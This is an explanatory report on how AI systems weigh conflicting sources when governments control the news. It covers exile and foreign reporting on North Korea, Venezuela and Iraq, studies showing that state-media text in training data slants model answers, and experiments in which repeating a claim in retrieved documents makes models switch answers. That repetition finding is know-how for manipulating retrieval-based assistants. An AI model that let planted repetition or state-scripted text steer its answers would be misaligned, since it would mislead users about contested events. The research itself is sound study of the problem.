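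Naming the dead, as Iran's official list does, makes it risky to invent entries but does much less to prevent omissions. Omissions come to light only if families can report them safely. Families in Gaza could do so through an online form, which introduced errors but also added thousands of deaths missing from the hospital list.

A system should judge an authority's corrections by whether errors become rarer, whether the corrections go both ways and whether the authority explains them. If the system counted every removed name against the authority, it would prefer one that never admits a mistake. Gaza's ministry does well on the first two criteria, since its later lists have few faulty entries and it has restored names that it had wrongly removed. It did badly on the third in March 2025, when it changed the list without notice. A system should also check which edition of a list an article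 used, because one based on the October 2024 list may count people whom the ministry has since found alive.

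## How accurate exile sources and foreign reporting have proved

Exile groups and foreign newsrooms can publish what a government forbids, but they usually rely on others for the information. Their accuracy has depended mostly on how those sources knew, for example from a document, from seeing the event or from a neighbour's story.

### What people abroad can find out

In 2009 a group of North Korean defectors in Seoul reported that Pyongyang was revaluing its currency, and South Korean officials confirmed the details days later. Outsiders have confirmed few other reports from such groups, according to *Defectors play big role in North Korean rumour mill* (2014), an AP investigation published in Dawn.

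Most of the groups that smuggle out news have ten sources or fewer inside the country. The sources phone at dawn or late at night, when security officers are less likely to be out with signal detectors. They take enormous risks, and one of the two people who got the currency story out was arrested after a later assignment and died during interrogation. Many sources are relatives or friends of the defectors, and they often get cash or gifts, which gives them a reason to have something to tell on every call.

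These networks know some subjects much better than others. Ahn Kyung Su, a researcher in Seoul, suspects that most sources are ordinary people who pick up rumours in border markets. Traders there would soon learn that their banknotes had lost value, but they would have no way of knowing why a general had disappeared. The networks also missed an event that thousands of residents must have known about, the collapse of a 23-storey apartment building in Pyongyang in May 2014. State media were the first to report it, five days later.

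Political aims affect which stories exile groups drop. Kim Seong Min, who ran the defectors' station Free North Korea Radio, told AP that all stories about the North are good "as long as they don't praise that country". An editor with that standard has little reason to hold back a weak story that makes the government look bad. A member of his group reported that a top official, Choe Ryong Hae, had been detained, and days later state television showed Choe on an inspection trip with Kim Jong Un.

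A government that hosts exiles can also distort what they say. The Diplomat (2024) describes a defector who spoke about an execution in April 2022 for consuming and sharing South Korean songs and films. In a promotional video, South Korea's Unification Ministry mentioned only the watching and not the sharing, which made the punishment look even more extreme. An AI system that finds such a video should look for the witness's own words before repeating its claims.

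### Venezuela's tally sheets

Outsiders can examine documents in ways they can't examine a phone call, and Venezuela's opposition had documents after the presidential election of 28 July 2024. Shortly after midnight, the government-controlled electoral council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González by 51.2% to 44.2%. It gave no results by polling station and blamed a cyberattack. ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets* reports that the opposition leader María Corina Machado responded within a day, saying that her coalition had collected more than two-thirds of the tally sheets and that Maduro had lost.

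The sheets come from the voting machines. A voter picks a candidate on a touchscreen, checks a printed slip and puts it in a ballot box. When voting ends, the machine prints a sheet with the totals, security codes and the signatures of poll workers and party witnesses. Witnesses from every party, including the government's, may keep a copy. Kronick (2024) explains in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* that poll workers are then supposed to open about half the boxes and count the slips by hand, but a journalist who covers Venezuelan elections told her the real share is probably nearer 30%.

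The most thorough outside test is in the Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025). The electoral council had invited observers from the Center, an American organisation. By 1 August the opposition had posted results from 24,533 of 30,026 polling stations, with 67.1% of the vote for González and 30.4% for Maduro. The observers examined original tally sheets and found that they had the council's security paper, signatures and codes. They also compared photographs of 100 randomly chosen sheets with the opposition's typed data and found no discrepancies. The photographs varied in quality, as one would expect if tens of thousands of people had taken them on their own phones.

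They then calculated that the missing sheets could not have reversed the result. González led by 3,915,001 votes, and the missing polling stations had 3,576,544 registered voters. Even if all of them had voted for Maduro, González would have won by 50.2% to 47.8%.

Several other checks established less than they seemed to. The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) found all the expected security features in a small sample of tally sheets, but the panel didn't review the vote totals. AP reporters Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis (2024) also found a clear González lead in the sheets, but acknowledged in *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results* that they couldn't verify the sheets were authentic. AltaVista (2024), a civil society project, estimated a result of 66.1% to 31.4% from 997 voting centres in a sample it had registered publicly.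 But it obtained its sheets through opposition witnesses, according to Caracas Chronicles' *What are the Chances that Maduro Actually Won?* (2024). AltaVista's result is therefore good evidence that the opposition didn't publish only the sheets from its best polling stations, but weaker evidence against forgery.

Kronick's argument about forgery is more convincing because it depends on what the opposition's enemies could have published. Maduro's witnesses could keep copies of the same sheets, and the electoral council held the forms from the hand counts. If the opposition had faked its numbers, thousands of government supporters and officials would have had papers that proved it and a strong reason to publish them. When she wrote, more than three weeks after the vote, nobody had produced a credible rival sheet, which is strong evidence against forgery.

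The council's own first totals also appear to have been calculated from rounded percentages. It gave Maduro 5,150,092 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704, for a total of 10,058,774. Multiplying that total by 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% and rounding to whole votes gives exactly those three numbers. Real counts almost never fall so precisely on tenths of a percent. Caracas Chronicles quotes a calculation that puts the odds of this happening by chance at roughly one in 100 million. Someone who had only the total and the rounded percentages could have calculated the votes innocently, but the council would still not have been announcing actual counts.

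The tally sheets are only a partial success for exile sources, because González didn't flee to Spain until September. In July the opposition had witnesses inside polling stations with a legal right to the documents, and few groups abroad have comparable access.

The opposition's claims alone would also have been unreliable. In 2013 its candidate, Henrique Capriles, claimed fraud after losing to Maduro by about 224,000 votes. The electoral council expanded the hand count to every ballot box, and the slips matched the machine counts except for a tiny number of missing slips. A fingerprint check found 245 definite duplicates and 10,726 possible ones, far too few to change the result. Kronick concludes that the paper trail supported the government in 2013 and the opposition in 2024. In July 2026 the CIA released material alleging government election fraud from 2012 onwards, according to Euronews'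 *CIA confirms chavista electoral fraud system in Venezuela* (2026). That may reopen the question, though the United States had sided with the opposition.

Two years after the 2024 vote, the electoral council still hadn't published results by polling station, according to Runrun.es' *A dos años del 28J* (2026). *Elías Jaua admite que “no se pudieron explicar ni argumentar” los resultados* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Jaua, a former vice-president, admitted in November 2026 that the results could not be explained and that he couldn't say who should have become president.

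### The reported execution of Hyon Song-wol

On 29 August 2013 the conservative South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo reported in *Kim Jong-un's Ex-Girlfriend 'Shot by Firing Squad'* (2013) that North Korea had executed the singer Hyon Song-wol, a former girlfriend of Kim Jong Un, along with other performers. The article gave the dates of the arrests and the shooting, and said that the killers used machine guns, that the victims' families had to watch and that some of the victims owned Bibles. It credited unnamed "sources in China", who could have been traders, officials or defectors. The Los Angeles Times repeated the story the same day in *North Korea’s Kim reportedly has ex-girlfriend, 11 others executed* (2013).

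In October the head of South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers in a closed session that he knew of the execution of "some 10 people associated with the Unhasu Orchestra", according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times (2014). His statement reached the public through two lawmakers and a news agency. The quoted words don't mention Hyon, but a reader who already believed the first story could easily take them as proof of it.

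North Korea denounced the reports as the work of "psychopaths", as it probably would have done even if Hyon were dead. But on 16 May 2014 state television showed her giving a speech at a national meeting of artists. The broadcast was stronger evidence than the denial because it would have been hard to fake if she had been killed. Four years later, ahead of the Winter Olympics, she travelled to South Korea, where foreign reporters could see her for themselves.

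A system that excluded state media would have discarded the broadcast that disproved the story. It might still have learned about the broadcast from foreign newspapers, but only because they drew on North Korean television. The original report may also have been partly right. According to the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea leader’s ‘executed’ ex-girlfriend shows up alive on TV* (2014), many analysts believed that executions had taken place but that Hyon wasn't among the victims.

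### How one article becomes hundreds

38 North's *The Gossip Mill* (2016) explains why such stories spread. South Korea is still formally at war with the North, its journalists often build a story on one anonymous source, and foreign outlets want clicks. When Reuters reports what a Seoul newspaper has published, other outlets cite Reuters, and the rumour gains the agency's credibility even though nobody has checked it.

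It happened again in 2019, when Chosun Ilbo, citing one anonymous source, reported that Kim Jong Un had executed his envoy to the United States, Kim Hyok Chol, and sent other senior officials to re-education camps. Reuters repeated the story within minutes, The New York Times followed, and agencies carried it to many local papers, according to DW's *North Korea* (2019). DW also ran it, attributing it to the South Korean source. The German tabloid Bild reported as fact that Kim had had the envoy shot. Two days later, one of the officials supposedly in a camp appeared on state television at a concert.

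An AI system searching that weekend would have found many pages from respected outlets but almost no independent evidence. The correspondents in Seoul knew that nobody could verify the report, and most turned down their editors' requests to write about it. Because the best-informed journalists wrote so little, a system that counted pages would have given their doubts hardly any weight.

An official, on-the-record statement deserves more attention than an anonymous tip because an institution has staked its reputation on it, but it can still be wrong. South Korea's intelligence service reported in February 2016 that General Ri Yong Gil had been executed, but he appeared at a party congress that May. In 2013, the same service had correctly broken the news that Kim Jong Un's uncle, Jang Song Thaek, had been arrested.

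### What it costs to keep a bureau

A news agency can avoid some of these mistakes by having reporters in the country. In DW's *Report of N. Korean defector raises eyebrows*, Jean Lee, who opened AP's Pyongyang bureau in 2012, complained of the South Korean media's "very low standards of quality" and objected to reports that rest on anonymous sources without cross-checking. But an agency needs the government's permission to operate in Pyongyang. Officials decide who gets a visa, and minders accompany foreign reporters and choose much of what they see.

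Local staff are easier to threaten than foreign correspondents, because they and their families can't easily leave the country. In April 2003, days after Baghdad fell, CNN's chief news executive, Eason Jordan, wrote in The New York Times that the network had for years withheld stories of brutality under Saddam Hussein. He said publishing them would have endangered Iraqis, especially CNN's Baghdad employees. Critics replied that CNN should have closed its Baghdad bureau if it couldn't report honestly from there. Jordan may have been right to protect his staff, but viewers had no way of knowing what CNN had left out.

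Official statements are also the easiest and safest material for a bureau to send. A reporter who quotes a minister needs no travel permit and puts no witness at risk. A report from an independent agency with a foreign capital in its dateline may therefore contain only information the government supplied, so a system should check who provided each fact before treating the report as first-hand.

### What foreign coverage misses

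To learn what reporters miss, researchers need a record of events that doesn't come from the news. For Afghanistan, the political scientist Nils Weidmann used the incident log that American and Coalition forces kept. As he described in Good Authority, he matched its entries for 2008 and 2009 with violent events that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program had extracted from international news.

*On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data* found that the reported location was within 50 kilometres of the actual one for about 80% of reported events. That distance is roughly the width of an average Afghan district, so a system can usually trust such a report for the district but shouldn't rely on it for the village. The study also found that reports were less accurate when few people were there to observe the event.

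These results concern events that reached the news. Weidmann also studied how mobile phone coverage affects which events get reported. Earlier research based on news reports had suggested that phone coverage increases violence. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2016) compared news reports with military records and found that part of this apparent effect came from better reporting, because journalists were more likely to hear about an attack where people had phones.

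The military log also has gaps, since soldiers record mainly what they encounter and have an interest in how they describe it. After an American airstrike in Herat province in 2008, the US military at first denied that any civilians had died, according to Inkstick's *Opportunity Seizure Part II*. The comparison also covers two years of one war, in which thousands of foreign troops were present to keep records, while no equivalent force was present during Iran's protests.

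Foreign coverage also varies with the country where a newspaper is based. Matthew Baum and Yuri Zhukov compared newspaper coverage of Libya's 2011 civil war across 113 countries in *Filtering Revolution* (2015). Newspapers in non-democracies under-reported protests and other nonviolent action against Muammar Gaddafi's government. They also largely ignored the government's atrocities and over-reported those of the rebels. Baum and Zhukov argue that editors in autocracies protect the idea that incumbents are legitimate, while editors in democracies prefer large and novel events. The comparison can't reveal what every newspaper missed, or how large the bias is in other wars. But it is a good reason not to assume that foreign reports are independent, because newspapers in different autocracies may have the same motive to slant their coverage even if they use different sources.

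### Iraq's weapons, 2002 and 2003

Saddam Hussein's government controlled information in Iraq, and before the 2003 invasion many Western newsrooms relied on their own governments and on Iraqi exiles to learn what it was hiding. On 8 September 2002 The New York Times reported that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes which American officials believed were for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television the same day. The newspaper had got the claim from other officials in the administration, so its story was not independent confirmation, although it seemed so to viewers.

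The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam and received American money, introduced defectors to both intelligence officers and journalists. In 2004 the newspaper company Knight Ridder revealed that the exile group had sent a Senate committee a list of 108 articles containing its information. Someone who read a dozen of those articles in different newspapers could reasonably have thought that a dozen newsrooms had investigated independently.

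In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, citing four human sources. A presidential commission found in 2005 that almost all of the intelligence on the laboratories had come from one of them, the defector known as Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled another of the four, an Iraqi major, a fabricator nine months before the speech, but the warning hadn't reached the people who needed it.

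Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that the tubes were for conventional rockets. In May 2004 The New York Times acknowledged that some of its coverage "was not as rigorous as it should have been". It also said that American officials who favoured intervention had eagerly confirmed the exiles' accounts, which made the stories look better supported than they were.

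Exiles were only partly to blame. The commission judged that sources linked to the Iraqi National Congress had little effect on the intelligence agencies' overall conclusions, and Curveball wasn't one of the group's defectors. Iraq's government had truthfully denied having the weapons, but that didn't make it a credible source, since it would have issued the same denial if it had been hiding them.

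### Corrections and the person who asks today

Western journalists and official inquiries exposed these errors. Knight Ridder's reporters were already publishing doubts in the autumn of 2002, and newspapers later examined their own coverage. Nobody in Saddam's Iraq could have published anything similar about his government. This is a good reason to trust an open press more than a controlled one, particularly on events from years ago that many people have had the chance and motive to check.

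Later corrections help much less on the day a story breaks. The invasion of Iraq began in March 2003, and most of the corrections came in 2004 or later. A system that answered a question about Iraq's weapons in February 2003 could not have relied on the inquiries that followed. It could only have checked whether anyone with access and a reason to disagree had examined the claim.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. A careful answer that month would have reported the American claims about Iraqi weapons, warned that many of them rested on unnamed officials and defectors, and given considerable weight to the inspectors' findings. It might still have concluded that Iraq probably had some chemical weapons,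 because Iraq had used them in the 1980s and had deceived inspectors before. But the evidence justified less confidence than the volume of coverage suggested.

Corrections also don't remove the original articles. DW notes that newspapers often place corrections where few readers will see them. A website about cults still hosts a copy of the Chosun Ilbo story about Hyon, with no note that she is alive. A system that retrieves that page needs to search for later news of her before repeating the report of her death.

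## What controlled media do to a model's training

If state-controlled media wrote much of a model's training text on a subject, their account may affect an answer even when the AI system retrieves nothing from them. The system can search for a later correction to an old news story it retrieves, but it can't do this for what the model learned in training, because training adjusts the model's parameters to predict text and keeps no record of who published which sentence.

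*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most thorough test of how controlled media affect a model's training. It consists of six linked studies, five of them on China.

### From an official script to a chatbot's answer

Chinese newspapers, including commercial ones, print articles that the central authorities have scripted. Waight and colleagues took 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set made from web crawls, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

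That is 41 times as many documents as Chinese-language Wikipedia supplied, counted by web address. The ratio was about 12 in a fairer comparison that searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way.

Official wording seems to have spread well beyond state-run outlets. Only 12% of the documents that matched official articles came from a known government or news site, and the ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching documents shared passages with an official article rather than reprinting it in full.

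Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of the same material in their models. The researchers gave five commercial models the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The official phrases weren't easier to guess, since their openings had more varied endings in ordinary web text. This material was therefore very probably in the models' training data, though that doesn't show that it changed their answers.

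To find out whether it could, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose original training included very little Chinese. They made three versions, each trained on up to 64,000 more documents. One version got scripted news, another got unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched for broad topic, year and length, and the third got general Chinese web text. The researchers then gave all three the same training in how to answer questions, mostly in English.

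After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the scripted-news version gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons with the original model, where 50% would mean no change. The other versions moved in the same direction, but less. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web text answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no but called the system a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

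The effect was weaker when the researchers asked in English. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, they should also favour China's government more in Chinese. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in both languages, without knowing which language each answer came from. On China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other subjects the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing. With an AI model as the judge, the figure for questions on China ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus.

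The fifth study found the same pattern in questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party. The researchers also looked at 98 conversations about Chinese politics that users had with ChatGPT in Chinese. In 46 of them, the user wanted a piece of writing, such as a school essay. Any official slant in such a text would reach its readers under the user's name.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. It put about 134 political questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer favoured its government more than the English answer did. In the freest countries, the two answers differed little, or the national-language answer was slightly less favourable. Only ten of the 37 countries had press conditions rated "difficult"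 or "very serious", and Iran wasn't among them.

### Which steps show a cause

Only the experiment with Llama shows that state media text changes a model's answers. The comparisons of Chinese and English prompts show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they can't show why.

| Study | Models and date of the test | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Official text in an open training set | No model; spring 2024 | Descriptive |
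| Completing official phrases | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet; January 2025 | Indirect evidence of what the models trained on |
| Extra training | Llama 2, repeated on Llama 3.1; training on Llama 2 in 2024 | Causal |
| Researchers' questions in Chinese and English | GPT-3.5 in November 2023; GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 in spring 2024 | Causal for language, not for state media |
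| Users' questions in Chinese and English | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3; September 2024 | Causal for language, not for state media |
| 37 countries | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3; early 2025 | Correlational |

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were already old when the researchers ran most of these tests. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that companies had essentially retired all the commercial models in the paper by the time it appeared. The researchers therefore repeated the phrase test and the comparisons between languages on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and report that the findings held.

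The newer models completed more of the official phrases than the older ones. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website, explains that only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment, which may account for part of the increase. The repeat of the 37-country test dropped every question that a model refused in either language. *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, reports that this removed 2.5% of the questions for GPT-5.5 but 33.6% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

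The Llama experiment also has a weakness, because the model was trained on the Chinese documents last, and models tend to be influenced most by their most recent training data. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other words. The experiment therefore shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed ChatGPT's.

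All of these tests also measure how favourable an answer is, not how accurate it is. None of the six studies checked, for example, whether a model gave a wrong death toll. English-language text has slants too, and on some questions the more favourable answer may be the better one.

### Other reasons why the language might matter

People who write in Chinese might think better of China regardless of censorship. The Llama experiment is partial evidence against this as the full explanation, because scripted news moved the model further than general Chinese text did. But general Chinese text also moved it somewhat, so ordinary writing probably accounts for part of the gap in commercial models. The effect of general text isn't a clean measure of culture, since people wrote much of it under censorship. The 37-country results are more helpful, because answers in Norwegian or Danish don't favour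 those countries' governments, as they should if writers everywhere favoured their own.

Translation could also distort the results. The judges saw both answers in one language, so one was always a translation. But if translating from Chinese made answers sound warmer, it should also have done so for questions about other countries, and the research assistants found no such effect.

Waight and colleagues tested whether the gap arises because English text is unusually hostile to unfree governments. They repeated 30% of the country questions with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. The pattern held, except for Claude 3 Sonnet in the comparison with Chinese.

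Answers about the United States were generally no more positive in the languages of less free countries. They would have been if models wrote blander, more positive answers about every country in languages they handle poorly, such as Tajik or Turkmen. Answers about China were somewhat more favorable in the languages of less free countries, perhaps because those countries' media also cover China more favorably.

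Tuning by developers is the hardest explanation to rule out. After the main training, companies train a model further on examples of good answers, and they may do this more thoroughly in English. Tuning can't explain the differences between the three versions of Llama, which were tuned identically. But when the researchers translated the tuning examples into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank. This suggests that tuning can hide some of what a model learned from state media, and outsiders don't know how much tuning companies do in each language.

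Together, the studies make it very likely that state media influence commercial models' answers about China. The evidence for the other countries is weaker, because no one has traced official scripts through Turkmen or Vietnamese training text in the same way.

### How much of the web comes from state media

Li and colleagues counted pages from the websites of state and public media. Their corpus, published in October 2026, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, all taken from the open training sets FineWeb and FineWeb-2.

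State and public media together supplied only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly because independent public media fell from about 0.22% of all English pages to 0.01%. Controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of all English pages (39% of 0.36%) to about 0.18% (93% of 0.19%).

The balance between controlled and independent pages changed twice. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent ones held steady. In 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold because publishers blocked crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for collections like these.

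A publisher that depends on subscriptions or licence fees has good reason to block crawlers, and some, such as The New York Times, are suing AI companies for using their work without payment. A state agency loses nothing when a crawler copies its articles, because the government funds it and wants the articles to circulate. As publishers restrict access to their work, free material makes up more of the training data. Developers can buy licences for text that the open crawls lack, so commercial models may be trained on a better mix of sources than the one in FineWeb.

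The 93% leaves out private newspapers, so it isn't a share of all news. "Controlled" also covers a wide range of outlets. Singapore's controlled outlets have more English pages in the corpus than China's, as do South Africa's and Qatar's, which include Al Jazeera.

Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 labels to every year, so even old Voice of America articles count as controlled. Using the same labels throughout means that relabelling can't produce a trend. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%. The choice of labels therefore affects the size of the share in both years much more than whether it rises.

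State media supply a larger share of web pages in languages with little other text. Their share is 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, but only 1.0% in Russian and 0.9% in Persian. A high share doesn't prove government control, since state media also supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two forms of written Norwegian, and those outlets are independent. In Uyghur, 58.5% of the state media pages come from controlled outlets and the rest have no label. Under the 2025 labels, "controlled" would also include any pages from Radio Free Asia's Uyghur service, so Beijing's share may be smaller than this figure suggests.

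State media account for only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in the corpus, while Waight and colleagues found official wording in 1.64% of Chinese documents. The two teams used different training sets, but some of the gap also comes from their methods, because a count by web address misses official passages on other sites, such as a biotech company's. For the same reason, the percentages for other countries with controlled media probably understate how widely official wording has spread.

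Repetition gives a text more weight in training. Crawlers return to the same pages, and FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Removing all repeats would cut the corpus from 79 million English articles to 21 million. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so one agency report can count several times in training, whether crawlers revisit the same page or several newspapers reprint it.

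### A source with no name attached

These findings matter for weighing claims because a model's starting belief may already come from state media. Suppose two systems read the same exile report of killings in a town, and both judge that the report is four times as likely if the killings happened. A system that starts with a 50% probability that they happened ends at 80%. One that starts at 10%, because its model learned about the town mainly from state newspapers, ends at 31%. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly, but one tells the user that the killings probably happened and the other that they probably didn't.

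The second system may also count the same source twice. If a state agency's past denials lowered the system's starting belief in a claim, and the system then retrieves a new denial from that agency, it should not count the new denial as independent evidence. The system can see that two retrieved pages share an origin, but it has no list of the pages behind a belief it formed in training.

Attribution fails in a similar way for claims learned in training. A system can write "officials say" before a claim from a retrieved Tasnim page because the page has Tasnim's name on it. But when thousands of training documents repeat a claim without a source, it looks like common knowledge, and the model may state it as fact. The official term for a detention camp or a protest movement can enter an answer this way even when every retrieved document is independent.

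In the Mashhad case, a model trained before 2026 will assess the new reports using what it learned from older text about how often Iranian police shoot protesters and whether exile groups exaggerate.

### Filtering, labelling and adding text

Neither Waight and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a remedy, but their results suggest where each of the main options would fall short.

Developers could filter state media out before training. A filter based on web addresses, like the one TildeOpen's developers used for sanctioned sites, would miss most of the official wording in CulturaX, because 88% of the matching documents came from sites that weren't known government or news sites. Matching the text itself would work better, but it requires a large collection of official articles, and researchers had to build the Chinese one from several years of newspapers. Filtering also can't restore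 what censors prevented people from writing. Since general Chinese web text also made Llama more favourable to the government, removing the scripted articles would probably reduce the slant but not eliminate it.

A filter that removed all government text would also remove useful facts, such as when parents should have their children vaccinated. In a side test, Waight and colleagues asked three models about childhood vaccination schedules in 59 countries, using each country's main language. The models most often gave the American schedule. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, they were more likely to get it right if most speakers of the language lived in that country, which suggests that they had learned it from that country's health authorities.

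Developers could keep the text and label each training document with the outlet's name, the date and the level of state control. Li and colleagues have released labels that make this possible for their 118 million articles. The model might then learn that certain claims appear mainly in controlled outlets. But if other sites carried unlabelled copies, it would learn that the claims also appear elsewhere, and nobody knows whether a model would use the labels when it answers. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by repeating the Llama experiment with labels on the scripted articles.

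Adding independent text in the same language directly addresses the shortage. Hausa, a West African language, is evidence that this can work. State and public media supply 7.0% of its web pages, about the same share as in Belarusian, but 97% of those state and public media pages come from independent outlets. Foreign public broadcasters probably wrote most of them, because Nigeria's own state media contributed almost nothing in languages other than English. Developers could pay exile newsrooms and public broadcasters for their archives, which would also give publishers a reason to let crawlers back in. They would still need to check what they bought, because exile outlets have their own interests, which could influence a model just as invisibly.

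Outsiders can't tell which of these steps a company has taken, which is one reason the researchers, writing in Good Authority, call for more openness about training data. They have no evidence that governments have set out to influence models, but they expect governments to try.

A system can also check for this problem when a user asks a question, by answering in both Persian and English before it searches. If the answers differ, its training has probably slanted at least one of them, and it should rely less on memory and more on documents it can name. Matching answers are less informative, because a developer could produce them by translating every question into English behind the scenes. Users in every language would then get whatever slant the English text has.

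## How models choose among conflicting retrieved documents

Developers and users seldom tell a model how to choose between retrieved documents that disagree. To study what models do by default, researchers have given them contradictory documents and varied who published the documents, how often a claim appears, and which country's media the search can reach.

### Governments over newspapers, newspapers over people

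Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether a document's named source affects which of two conflicting documents a model follows. Models have learned about real outlets, so the researchers used made-up facts and sources. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities from an existing test set and altered one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. This produced 7,440 pairs of tables that contradicted each other on one point, with both versions about equally plausible. For each pair, the model answered a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail.

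The invented sources were government agencies (such as the civil registry of a fictional place), local newspapers, named individuals and social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505. To measure the effect of a source, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to table A's answer with and without the names:

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives A's answer a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If the researchers then attribute A to a newspaper and B to a social media user, and the probability rises to 70%, the preference for the newspaper is 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any preference for A unrelated to its source. Because models often favour an answer for its position, the researchers also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

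Researchers tested 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked governments first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

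This is a sensible default for a date of birth, which a civil registry is well placed to know. But the invented agencies had no politics and nothing to gain from a false answer, and the test included no real government. It therefore doesn't show that a model would accept the Iranian interior ministry's account of people its own police shot, since the model may have learned to discount that ministry's claims. The results are a better guide to how models treat an unfamiliar agency, such as a provincial health office. Schuster and colleagues point out that institutions can be captured, and cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

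The tables alone gave no grounds for choosing either answer, so the researchers also ran a version with a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 4%, whether or not the tables had sources. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59% without sources but 46% with them, so adding made-up source names made that model more likely to choose an unsupported answer.

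### Repeated claims

Next, Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media users and gave the users' claim more support, in three different ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, credited to two users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, credited to the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table, credited to two users | 6.2 points |

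Repeating the table influenced the models much more than increasing the number of people who vouched for it. When the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media claim, even if the same user shared both copies. When two users shared a single copy, the models mostly stayed with the government's claim.

Repetition hurt the government in this test only because the researchers repeated the other side's claim. In a controlled information environment, a government can have both official status and repetition in its favour. A ministry issues a statement, the state news agency carries it, and a dozen newspapers reprint it. The exile group's account may appear only once, from an organisation that barely appears in the model's training data. Schuster and colleagues didn't test that combination, but their results give no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

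Telling models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B so that, when a table appeared twice, it gave the same probabilities as the original model gave when the table appeared once. They combined this with a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between a government source and a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. In conflicts between governments and social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%. The training examples had included only newspapers and individuals, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of source.

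A model trained this way would give a ministry much less credit for its reprints, but it would still favour the ministry. Its preference for governments over social media users rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points, which is the wrong direction when those users are the only witnesses to a shooting.

The experiment used English tables and multiple-choice questions, and the models had no chance to reason before answering, so a current chatbot may behave differently. However, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that bigger and newer models were better at shifting their beliefs towards true claims but no better at giving reliable sources more weight. Across models, the size of a change in belief was almost uncorrelated with the source's popularity (0.07) or reliability (0.03).

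When models rated each source first, their choices had a correlation of 0.09 with the sources' actual reliability and 0.46 with their own ratings. The models acted on their opinions of sources to some extent, but those opinions were often wrong. This suggests that accurate information about a source could help more than a general instruction to be careful.

### Territorial disputes

Li and colleagues tested retrieval from real state media in their experiment on 251 disputed territories. They asked 720 questions in the languages of the countries involved, so a question about Crimea might be in Russian, Ukrainian or English. For each question, the system retrieved the state media articles closest in meaning, and the model then had to name one of the claimants.

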